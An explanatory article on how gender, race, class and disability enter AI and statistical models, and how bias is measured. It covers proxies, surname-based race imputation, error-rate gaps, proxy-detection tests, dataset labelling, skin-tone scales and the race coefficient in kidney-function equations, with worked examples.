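# How gender, race, class and disability enter AI systems, and how bias along these lines is measured and reduced

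## How a person becomes data for a machine-learning model

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, or in how well it works for them. Most research on it concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Organisations use such programs to sort job applications, price loans, read medical scans and answer questions in ordinary language.

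Gender, race and disability are protected attributes in many countries, characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) lists the American protected attributes as race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability, which leaves out class. Some European laws come closer to covering class. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) lists ten states with grounds such as social origin, property or economic vulnerability.

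A model never meets the person it assesses. It receives numbers, and gender, race, class or disability can affect its output only through them.

### From application to score

Suppose a company receives more job applications than its staff can read and wants a model to rank them. Engineers turn each application into a row of features, the facts the model takes as input, such as years of experience, highest degree, postcode, and months between jobs. For past applicants, they add a label, the answer they want the model to predict, such as whether the person turned out to be a good employee. The model starts training with arbitrary weights on the features. The training program repeatedly compares the model's predictions for past applicants with their labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

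The trained model gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the company sets a decision threshold. An applicant who scores 0.71 gets an interview if the threshold is 0.6 but is rejected if it is 0.75.

"Good employee" has no natural measure, so someone has to choose one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of using punctuality as the label. If poorer staff live further from work, traffic and late trains delay them more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the label counts against them before training begins, even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else. Labels can also come from past human decisions, which carry a similar risk. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from its old admission files, and the program discriminated against women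 and applicants with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

### Embeddings and language models

When the data are CVs or photographs rather than tables, a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) converts each word, passage or picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The list is often thousands of numbers long. Training tends to give similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts, or to pictures that look alike. The list as a whole can carry the information "woman" even if no single number in it stands for that.

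A language model is a network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole answers by repeating this prediction. An employer can paste a CV into a language model and ask for a rating without supplying any hiring records. The rating then draws on patterns from the training text.

Post-training is further training, after this first pass over text, that shapes how the model behaves. Typically people or other models write or rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model so that its answers are more like the better ones. Post-training can stop a model from generating the claim that women are worse engineers. Whether it also changes the ratings the model gives to women's CVs has to be tested separately.

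### Explicit and implicit entry

A category such as race or gender enters an AI system explicitly when someone records it as a label, a data field, a coefficient (a fixed weight in a formula) or a statement in a prompt. It enters implicitly when other data carry information about it.

| Category | Explicit entry | Implicit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | A field with 1 for male and 2 for female | The first name on a CV |
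| Race | A ticked box on a form | A surname together with a postcode |
| Class | An income band on a benefits claim | An accent in a recorded interview |
| Disability | "I am deaf", typed to a chatbot | A long gap in a work history |

Everything in the right-hand column is a proxy, a feature or combination of features that can wholly or partly reveal a protected attribute. Deleting the explicit field leaves the proxies in the data, and several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Researchers sometimes remove the most obvious proxies as well. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) withheld sex and race from the models' features and, for a collection of short biographies, also used a version without names so that a model could not infer gender from them.

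Some proxies are bodily signifiers, meaning features of the body, or of how it moves or sounds, from which people or machines read a social category. Examples include skin colour, jaw shape, gait and vocal pitch. Names and dialects can also signal a social category, although a name is not part of the body and a dialect can be recognised in writing, without a voice. Parents choose names by a child's sex and their community's customs, and dialects develop among people who live near and talk to one another, so both closely follow social divisions. Readers and listeners know this and use names and dialects to place strangers in social categories.

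*Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) retells the linguist William Labov's classic 1964 demonstration that speech varies with class. Labov asked clerks in New York department stores for goods that were on the fourth floor and counted how often they dropped the R. Clerks in higher-status stores dropped it less often. *Classist Tools* (2024) reports that the performance of language tools also varies with speakers' socioeconomic class.

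Researchers can also use these signals of identity in correspondence experiments, where they submit applications that differ only in one signal, such as the name, and compare the replies.

### Who assigns the category

A person's race or gender can enter a dataset in four ways. The person may report it, or an observer may assign it, from looks alone or with the help of an accent and surname. An engineer may copy it from an official record, or a statistician may estimate (impute) it from other data.

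Official records often do not show how people were assigned to categories such as race. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The journalists who examined it took defendants' race from a Florida sheriff's files, and one of them told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Police elsewhere may ask people their race, copy it from a state record or judge it by appearance.

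Imputation estimates personal characteristics that are missing from data because of legal restrictions or reluctance. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, note that many American lenders are not allowed to collect race or sex. The standard method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from census data on their surname, then adjusts it for the racial make-up of the area where they live. In 2013 the US consumer finance regulator used this kind of imputation to detect racial disparities in car loans. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, show that errors in imputed probabilities distort estimates of how fairly a clinical algorithm performs.

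The four sources can classify the same person differently. An American with Lebanese parents might write "Arab" on a form that allows it. A receptionist might guess Hispanic, a hospital following the older federal standards would record this person as white, and a surname model would assign a percentage to each category. Such mismatches are well documented. Hanna and colleagues cite health studies in which people's own answers differ from their medical records, interviewers' judgements and death certificates.

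The right source of gender data depends on the purpose. Dong and Wang argue that gender imputed from photographs can validly measure discrimination by a recruiter browsing online profiles, because the recruiter reacts to the gender they perceive. Self-reported identity may measure it less well. They argue the reverse for the pay gap. They still consider every such imputation illegitimate because it overrides people's own account of their gender, and would allow it only where it brings anti-discrimination benefits that no other reasonable means could achieve.

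### How the four categories differ as data

Gender is the simplest to store because most datasets allow it only two values. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), a health-software company's audit of its own product, reduced whatever the clinical notes contained about gender to "Female" and "Male". A single column with these values cannot separate identity from appearance or bodily sex, and it has no entry for nonbinary people.

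Governments define official racial categories and revise them. The US Office of Management and Budget set five groups in 1977, including Hispanics. In 1997 it reclassified Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, gave Pacific Islanders their own group and let people choose several races. A 2024 revision merged the race and ethnicity questions again and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the government has since postponed the deadline for agencies to comply to September 2029 and is reconsidering the revision.

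In September 2026 the administration went further and proposed to drop race from the 2030 census, which would end a practice dating from 1790. The proposed rule from the Census Bureau (2026) refers to "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The public comment period closed on 13 October, and Congress has final authority over the census.

After people fill in the boxes, staff assign a number to every answer, a step that a Census Bureau notice calls coding. Machine-learning researchers then often merge the codes into fewer categories. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* uses a census extract in which code 1 means White, and merges all the other codes into "Non-White".

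Datasets seldom record class. Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts in the main archive of language-technology research and found only 20 papers that discussed class more than in passing. One practical obstacle, they write, is that a sound measure of class takes at least four questions, on matters such as education, income, occupation and a person's own sense of rank, while gender and race take one each. Many people also find questions about salary rude. Most researchers therefore use a single stand-in for class, such as restaurant prices, which one team used.

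Insurance can also stand in for socioeconomic status. Selvaraj and colleagues classed patients with commercial or employer plans as high in status, and those on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, or on plans from the public insurance marketplaces as low. They left out Medicare patients, who qualify mainly by age. Address is another stand-in. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) links Californian census data to the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by disadvantage. Each census area in that analysis has at least 100,000 residents, so the index describes a person's surroundings but only loosely describes the person.

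Disability is also hard to record in a single column, but for different reasons. It covers bodily, cognitive and sensory differences, and *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) stresses that it can come and go in the same person and depend on the situation. The paper also describes two rival accounts of disability. The medical model locates it in an individual's impairment, while the social model locates it in environments and attitudes that disable people.

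American surveys mostly ask about function. The six standard questions, which *Disability Diagnoses Identified by the American Community Survey 6-Question Sequence* describes, cover hearing, seeing, cognition, mobility, self-care and independent living. The choice of questions changes who counts:

- In a sample of 1,916 people for *Counting everyone*, the six questions missed 0.7% of those with a sensory disability but 17.8% of those with a mental illness.
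- In the survey behind *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, the same six questions identified nearly 20% of adults as disabled, and a rival set about 10%. Adding a plain question about whether people identify as disabled raised the lower figure to 21%.

Many people also keep a disability to themselves at work. Of 1,000 disabled working-age adults in Signal49's *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*, 57.0% had told a prospective employer about their disability when applying for a job. Disability:IN's *2025 Disability Index Report* found that a median of 3.5% of employees internationally identify themselves as disabled in company records. A blank disability field in a hiring dataset can therefore mean either that a person has no disability or that they preferred not to say.

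### Counting a model's errors

Suppose the company can check its model against 200 past applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The company labelled 40 applicants in each group as suitable and 60 as unsuitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, model advances | 32 | 24 |
| Suitable, model rejects | 8 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, model advances | 12 | 6 |
| Unsuitable, model rejects | 48 | 54 |
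| Sensitivity | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives, here suitable people, whom the model marks as positive. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom it marks as positive. A suitable applicant from group B is twice as likely to be rejected as one from group A. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, since the model is right about 80 people in group A and 78 in group B. All these figures are calculated as if the label were correct, so a biased label distorts them too.

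Unlike both rates, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three suitable applicants score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two unsuitable ones score 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable applicant. The suitable applicant scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

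Lowering all five scores by 0.2 doesn't change their order or the AUROC, but only one suitable applicant now passes a threshold of 0.55, instead of two. Two groups can therefore have the same AUROC but very different chances of an interview.

### Encoding, use and group gaps

A group gap is a difference between groups in a model's accuracy, error rates or decisions, like the one in the table. Selvaraj and colleagues measured group gaps in their system, which recommends whether an insurer should approve a treatment. They define the gap as Δ = p₁ − p₀, where each p is one group's error rate measured against the decisions of human reviewers. Across 7,166 cases, they found no gap of practical importance for most attributes, but they had too few patients in some racial groups to draw a conclusion about race.

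Measuring a gap does not identify its cause. Two other properties of a model, encoding and use, can help explain it. A model encodes an attribute, such as gender, if information about that attribute can be recovered from the model's embeddings. Researchers test for this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embeddings. Use is how much the model's output changes when researchers remove or alter that information.

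*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a direct way to measure how much a model uses features that stand in for protected attributes. The auditor scores a candidate, resets those features to the values of a privileged group, scores the candidate again and records the change in score. The tests used records of defendants and census records, not data on job applicants. In the census records, an income above $50,000 was treated as a decision to advance the candidate.

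Encoding an attribute, using it, and making errors at different rates across groups are separate properties of a model. A model's embeddings may encode gender from first names even though its scores don't change when an auditor swaps the names. Error rates can differ between groups even if the model doesn't use the attribute, for instance because the training data held few examples from one group. And a model may use race yet make errors at equal rates across groups, if knowing race corrects for a feature that means different things in different groups.

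Allocative harm is the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, as when suitable people in group B miss out on interviews. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or from its failure to recognise the group at all. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman causes this kind of harm, as does a form that offers a nonbinary applicant only "male" and "female".

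American discrimination law instead distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding by a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule affects groups unequally. An employer that marks applicants down for their race commits disparate treatment. The punctuality label could produce disparate impact without anyone at the company having thought about race. If the company holds no data on race, it would have to collect or impute some to check whether this had happened.

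## Theory: how a model recovers a category it was never given

Fairness through unawareness is the attempt to prevent discrimination by deleting the column that records race or gender. Most researchers consider it inadequate because the proxies left in the data form a redundant encoding, a second copy of the same information. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that with enough features the deletion may achieve nothing, because training on the redundant encoding produces essentially the same model as before.

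Among Americans, visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, too small on its own to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history containing many such clues allows a much better guess. Sometimes a single input is enough. Models can predict gender from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy.

A model can learn to rely on a category without being designed to do so. Barocas and colleagues imagine a start-up that predicts people's income from their genome. DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States. Training a model only to reduce errors in predicted income can therefore lead it to rely on ancestry.

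### How weak signals combine

Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, so the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a feature is three times as common among members as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, observing that feature multiplies the odds by three. Each further feature of the same strength multiplies them by three again.

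| Features observed | Odds of membership | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | about 96% |

If 60% of members and 20% of others have each feature, only about 8% of members have all five. Each missing feature halves the odds of membership (40% ÷ 80%). Someone with three of the five has a 43% probability of membership, so the model recovers the category much better for some people than for others.

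The multiplication also assumes that the features are independent within each group, so a member who has one is no more likely than other members to have the rest. Postcode, school district and nearest bank branch are not independent, because all three depend on where a person lives. If all five features reflected only a single fact like this, they would count as one feature and the probability would stay at 25%. Features that partly overlap give a probability between 25% and the figure for independent features.

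Even a simple model can do this calculation. Logistic regression, one of the most common methods for tables of data, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Adding a weight to that total multiplies the odds.

### Simple and complex proxies

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish simple proxies, which are single features that reveal a category, from complex proxies, which are features that reveal it only in combination. They found a simple proxy in Adult, a widely used extract from the 1994 US census. One column records each person's relationship to the householder, and 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are male. A model could use this column to infer the sex of those people almost perfectly, even if the sex column were deleted.

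Age and attendance at a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year can together form a complex proxy for sex. Once enough women have graduated, neither feature reveals much about sex on its own, but the combination identifies older former pupils as men. An engineer who reads down a list of columns will notice "husband" but could easily miss this combination.

Weerts and colleagues also distinguish between a proxy's capacity (how well it can reproduce the protected attribute) and its use (whether it affects the model's predictions). This is similar to the distinction between encoding and use, except that capacity concerns the input data rather than the model's embeddings.

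*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) shows that a feature's capacity depends on the population, the other features and the type of model. A feature might correlate with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. The language people speak at home is much better evidence that they are immigrants if the data also include their country. And a model that only adds weighted features will struggle to recover an attribute that can be recovered only by multiplying two features together.

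### A test for proxy capacity

Lenders often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, but regulators have given them no numerical standard for doing so. Sharma proposes one in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026). Sharma works for Upstart, an American company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

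The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bins for a number or one region per category, and finds the group's share of the people in each. It flags the feature if the share in any region reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole dataset, and B, the strength of evidence, is how many times more common the region's values must be among members than among others. The formula applies Bayes' rule in the same way as the table above. With π = 0.1 and B = 3, T is 25%.

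A fixed cut-off of 95% looks simpler, but it demands very different amounts of evidence for groups of different sizes.

| Group's share | Evidence demanded by a fixed 95% cut-off | T when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 3% | about 614 | 37% |

With the fixed cut-off, a feature must provide over 30 times as much evidence to count as a proxy for the smallest group as for a group that makes up half the data. Fixing B instead keeps the required evidence the same for every group and lets the cut-off vary.

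The test uses the highest share in any region because averages can hide a small range of values that identifies a group. In one simulation, Sharma concentrated a group in the middle of a feature's range. The feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02, and its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. But the highest regional share was 86%, above the threshold of 82.6%. On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" for men, "wife" for women, and several countries of origin, including Haiti and the Philippines, for racial groups.

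The test's main weakness is that it examines one feature at a time. With B = 19 and a group share of 10%, the threshold is 68%. Each of the five features in the earlier example alone raises the probability of membership to only 25%, so all five pass, although together they raise it to 96%. Sharma acknowledges that the test misses complex proxies and leaves them to checks for disparate impact. The organisation running the test also chooses B, so a lender can make the test as lenient as it likes.

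Sharma proposes correcting a flagged feature as an alternative to deleting it. A second model, the feature adjuster, uses each person's other features to calculate a correction, which it adds to the flagged feature. Training rewards corrections that break up pockets where one group is concentrated, and penalises large corrections. The adjuster needs data on group membership only during training.

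In simulations with strongly predictive proxies, adjusting the feature kept 68% to 90% of the AUROC that deleting it would have lost. In a test on Californian census data, one type of adjuster kept 51% to 89%, although deletion would have lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. The adjuster does not remove what the other features reveal about the category in combination.

### What happens to the deleted column's effect

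A small regression, which fits a formula to past cases, shows how deleting an attribute changes the weights on other features. Suppose managers have rated 100 men and 100 women, and gave women 10 points less for the same work. Twenty of the men and 80 of the women once worked part time, which had no effect on their ratings. With gender in the data, the regression finds exactly this:

rating = 70 − 10 × woman + 0 × part-time

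Without gender, it can only compare people who have worked part time with those who haven't. The first group is 80% women and averages 62 points. The second is 20% women and averages 68. The formula becomes

rating = 68 − 6 × part-time

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The new weight is the feature's own effect plus the omitted attribute's effect multiplied by the difference in the share of women: 0 + (−10) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −6. If part-time work had itself lowered ratings by 2 points, the weight would be −8, and the formula alone would not show how much of that came from gender.

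Deleting gender also shifts some of the penalty from one group of individuals to another. Scores for men who worked part time fall from 70 to 62, and scores for women who never did rise from 60 to 68. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 10 points to 3.6, but adding better proxies for gender would widen it again towards 10.

Unawareness can therefore do some good when the proxies are weak. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) agree that it cannot guarantee fairness but argue that it is worth trying. Model multiplicity means that many models can predict an outcome about equally well while treating groups differently. Across several datasets, they found that leaving out the protected attribute could narrow the gap in favourable decisions between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. They report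 the same result for leaving gender out of a model that assigned unemployed people to job training.

Höltgen and Oliver also show that including the attribute can exaggerate a disparity. In an extreme case, 55% of men and 45% of women succeed at a job, and a model's only input is gender. It gives every man a score of 0.55 and every woman 0.45. Both scores are correct on average, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the men and none of the women, so a 10-point gap in success rates becomes a 100-point gap in acceptance rates.

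Withholding the category from a model ("unawareness") can also do harm. Barocas and colleagues note that if the features are few, hand-picked and roughly independent, deleting the category may actually remove the information about it. They add that the choice of medication sometimes legitimately depends on race, when race correlates with an underlying cause, and that ignoring race could then harm the patient.

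### Label bias

In the regression example, the unfairness began with the managers' ratings. This is called label bias, which means that the recorded target is a skewed measure of what the organisation wants to know. Arrest records are a skewed measure of crime if police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and diagnoses are a skewed measure of illness if some patients struggle to see a doctor. A widely used American health algorithm had a similar flaw because it predicted the cost of care instead of illness.

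Predictions can then skew the records further. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate, where police record more offences because they patrol more. A system trained on those records can send still more patrols there.

Label bias harms a group more when the model has good proxies for membership in that group. In the earlier example, two groups of 100 applicants each had 40 suitable people. If managers had recorded half of group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable, the records would show 40 suitable people in group A and 20 in group B. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would learn that 30% of each group was suitable. With good proxies, it would learn 40% for A and 20% for B, reproducing the managers' error in full.

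In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this interaction on five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, removed some or all of its members from the training data, and made proxies stronger or weaker. They then measured the models' fairness on unaltered data.

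Removing group members from the training data did less damage than researchers commonly assume, while label bias combined with proxies could do far more. This suggests collecting more data from a neglected group may not help much if the labels are wrong. However, the unaltered test data may also contain label bias. For example, COMPAS, one of the seven datasets, does not record reoffending by people who were never caught.

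### Must a proxy work through group membership?

Under Sharma's test, a feature counts as a proxy whenever its values reveal group membership strongly enough. Tschantz objects to definitions of this kind with the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The genetic test's result correlates with race, but a model that uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is relying on the variant that causes the disease. It seems odd to call the result a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

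Under a narrower definition, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome through group membership. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz hold a version of this view, which Weerts and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men. A model that has no data on gender or driving style may use part-time work as a proxy for gender, predicting lower risk for part-time workers because they are more often women.

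Their contrasting case is a hiring model that favours applicants with a wide vocabulary. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious. The model would disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would predict qualifications through its link to education, so under the narrower definition vocabulary is not a proxy for religion.

Sharma objects that, under this definition, whether a variable counts as a proxy depends on the prediction task, and that applying the definition requires data on outcomes. The dependence on the task is not much of a flaw, since the sickle-cell result could be an innocent input for predicting anaemia and a suspicious one for predicting loan defaults. The need for outcome data is a real limitation, because those data may contain label bias.

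American credit scores provide a test of both definitions. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), staff linked 301,536 anonymous credit records to personal data held by the Social Security Administration. They built a scoring model from 19 characteristics, such as late payments and debts, and ranked people from 0 to 100. Black people scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white people. A credit score therefore contains some information about race, so it is to some degree a proxy under the broader definition.

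To apply the narrower definition, the staff estimated the weights again while accounting for race, which amounts to putting the omitted variable back. One version used only non-Hispanic white borrowers. Another used all borrowers and gave each racial group its own baseline, which the staff left out when they calculated scores. In both versions, Black people's average score rose by only 0.1 points. The original weights therefore reflected almost no separate effect of race, so the characteristics were not proxies for it in the narrower sense.

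Length of credit history reveals age almost by definition, since nobody aged 20 has held an account for 30 years. Federal Reserve staff found that leaving age out of the model pushed the weights on the average age of a person's accounts closer together. As a result, people under 30 scored about 0.4 points higher, and those aged 62 or older about 1.5 points lower, than they would have with age-neutral weights. Omitted-variable bias would produce this pattern if older people repaid slightly less reliably than younger people with similar records.

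Even after the staff accounted for age, the length of people's credit history still helped predict whether they would repay. It was therefore partly a proxy for age and partly a predictor in its own right, which a yes-or-no definition of a proxy does not capture. Deleting it would have discarded both parts. The Federal Reserve suggested that lenders could keep it but use the age-neutral weights, which would remove the age effect with less loss of accuracy than deletion.

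Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" covers several related concerns and has no single clear definition. The broader definition is more useful for finding features to investigate, because it needs no outcome data and shows what a model could exploit. The narrower one comes closer to showing whether a model uses other features as a stand-in for race. But it does not explain the 28-point gap in credit scores, and the Federal Reserve lacked the data on wealth, employment and education that might have explained it.

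## Studies of datasets: how categories are written in

The Federal Reserve could compare credit scores by race only because a government agency had already recorded borrowers' race. Someone had to choose the categories for every such record and decide how to assign people to them. Dataset studies examine those choices by reading labels, documentation and the rules for discarding data. These studies describe the data available for training a model, but they don't show what the model learned from it.

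### Race and gender in face databases

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 image databases that they found by searching 277 research papers on facial analysis. In 33 databases, every image had a gender label, and 15 of those also labeled every image by race. Another 25 gave only summary figures, such as the percentage of women, and 34 gave no information on gender or race.

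The racial categories varied widely. One database divided faces into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another used "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Gender almost always had two values. One database paired "male" with "attractive woman" and had no label for other women.

Few of the creators explained their labels:

| | Race (15 databases) | Gender (33 databases) |
|---|---|---|
| Described how they assigned the labels | 6 | 4 |
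| Gave a source for the categories | 3 | 2 |

These counts come from documentation, so they show poor reporting rather than careless labelling. Where creators did describe their methods, the labels often rested on quick judgements of appearance. One team had 33 people whose records gave inconsistent races, and assigned each a race by taking the majority of the person's records, inspecting the photographs or choosing "Other". Another team showed each face to three online workers and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The labels then look reliable partly because the faces that people find hard to classify have been discarded.

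### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, shaped a decade of research on image recognition. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to sort pictures into them. As a result, words used as insults became categories for photographs of people.

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 subcategories under "person" in the ImageNet dataset. Some named races and nationalities. Others, such as "unskilled person", "failure", "crazy" and "spastic", described class or disability, often with contempt. A photograph of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser". To show the effect of these categories, they trained a model only on the person categories and let the public upload pictures of themselves for it to label.

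In September 2019 the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 1,593 person categories it considered offensive or sensitive, along with about 600,000 images. It found only 158 of the remaining 1,239 person categories easy to recognise by sight. The person labels probably had limited direct influence on other models, because most researchers trained on a smaller subset of ImageNet with almost no person categories.

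### Disability and class

ImageNet was unusual in labelling disability and class. Scheuerman and colleagues looked only for race and gender, so we can't tell from their study how many face databases record anything else. Cercas Curry and colleagues found only 20 papers on class, which suggests a similar gap in language research.

One dataset of North Carolina voters includes each person's self-reported race. Its only stand-ins for class are the median income, poverty rate and unemployment rate of the person's postal area. The researchers who compiled it used no disability field, so they could not check for a disability gap.

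### Labelling skin

Some researchers label skin tone because racial categories change over time and between countries. The two main scales measure different things:

| Label | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary gender | Usually how an observer or a record classifies someone | Nonbinary people |
| Census race | An official group that a person or an observer chooses | Differences in appearance within a group |
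| Fitzpatrick type (I–VI) | How readily skin burns and tans | Skin colour itself |
| Monk tone (1–10) | How light or dark skin looks | Ancestry and identity |

Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale in the 1970s to set doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. According to *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), the original scale covered only white skin, and a 1988 update added two types for darker skin. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the newer Monk Skin Tone scale, a row of ten colour swatches, to cover a broader range of tones.

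Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had annotators place faces on the Monk scale. The annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.935.

In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (2025), Cu, Dundas and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.41 for both scales, using photographs of 90 hospital patients. The samples probably explain part of the difference. Matias and colleagues checked agreement on 100 people from each of the ten tones, and disagreeing by one tone matters little when the sample spans the whole scale. Cu and colleagues' patients mostly had lighter skin, and the annotators saw only cropped foreheads and cheeks. *Skin Deep* (2023)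 suggests that annotators agree less about patches of skin than about whole faces, because patches give them less context.

Annotators can also share a bias. In Cu and colleagues' study, annotators rated patients closer to the middle of both scales than the patients rated themselves. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) compared skin tone ratings by five professional photographers in India with ratings by five in the United States. The two groups differed significantly on three images, and the photographers in India chose lighter tones in the two examples the paper details. A couple of such differences could arise by chance among dozens of images, but a larger experiment with online workers in five regions also found systematic regional differences.

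Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, measured the skin tone of 64 patients in several ways. Two raters using the Monk scale in person agreed with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Online workers who estimated Fitzpatrick type from close-up photographs matched the dermatologists' assessment 55.8% of the time. They did best on type VI (79.6%) and worst on type IV (36.1%).

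The choice of skin-tone scale can change an audit's results. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on harmless skin lesions, and its risk scores differed more between tones far apart on the Monk scale than between types far apart on the Fitzpatrick scale. An auditor who used only Fitzpatrick types could underestimate how much the classifier's scores vary with skin colour.

### A race coefficient in a medical formula

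Sometimes a category enters a model as a number in a formula. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. An equation that American laboratories used from 2009 had this form:

estimated function = (value from creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black

An older equation for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.212 for Black patients. In the studies behind such equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. Many doctors attributed this to greater muscle mass, but critics disputed that explanation.

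The coefficient made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay treatment. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. If two patients' creatinine, age and sex gave a value of 18, the one recorded as white would qualify, but the one recorded as Black would have an estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and would have to wait until the value before multiplication fell to about 17.3.

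In 2021 researchers published a replacement equation without race, and a task force of American kidney specialists recommended it. The researchers had refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the race coefficient. In tests against directly measured kidney function, the old equation overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. Deleting the coefficient would have underestimated Black patients' function by 7.1. The new equation underestimates it by 3.6 and overestimates other patients' function by 3.9, so the error for Black patients changed direction but stayed almost the same size.

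The American transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, more than 14,300 of them had received an average of two years of extra waiting time.

### Estimating race from a surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the standard way to impute a person's race, starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the person's surname. It multiplies each group's share by the fraction of that group's national population that lives in the person's area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

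Here is the calculation for an invented surname and area, with only three groups:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Members of the group living in the area, per 100,000 nationally | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Product ÷ total (1.85) | 65% | 30% | 5% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but adding the address makes Black the most likely group. If the numbers in the second row were 1, 4 and 2 instead, the probability of being Black would be only 15%. The method assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

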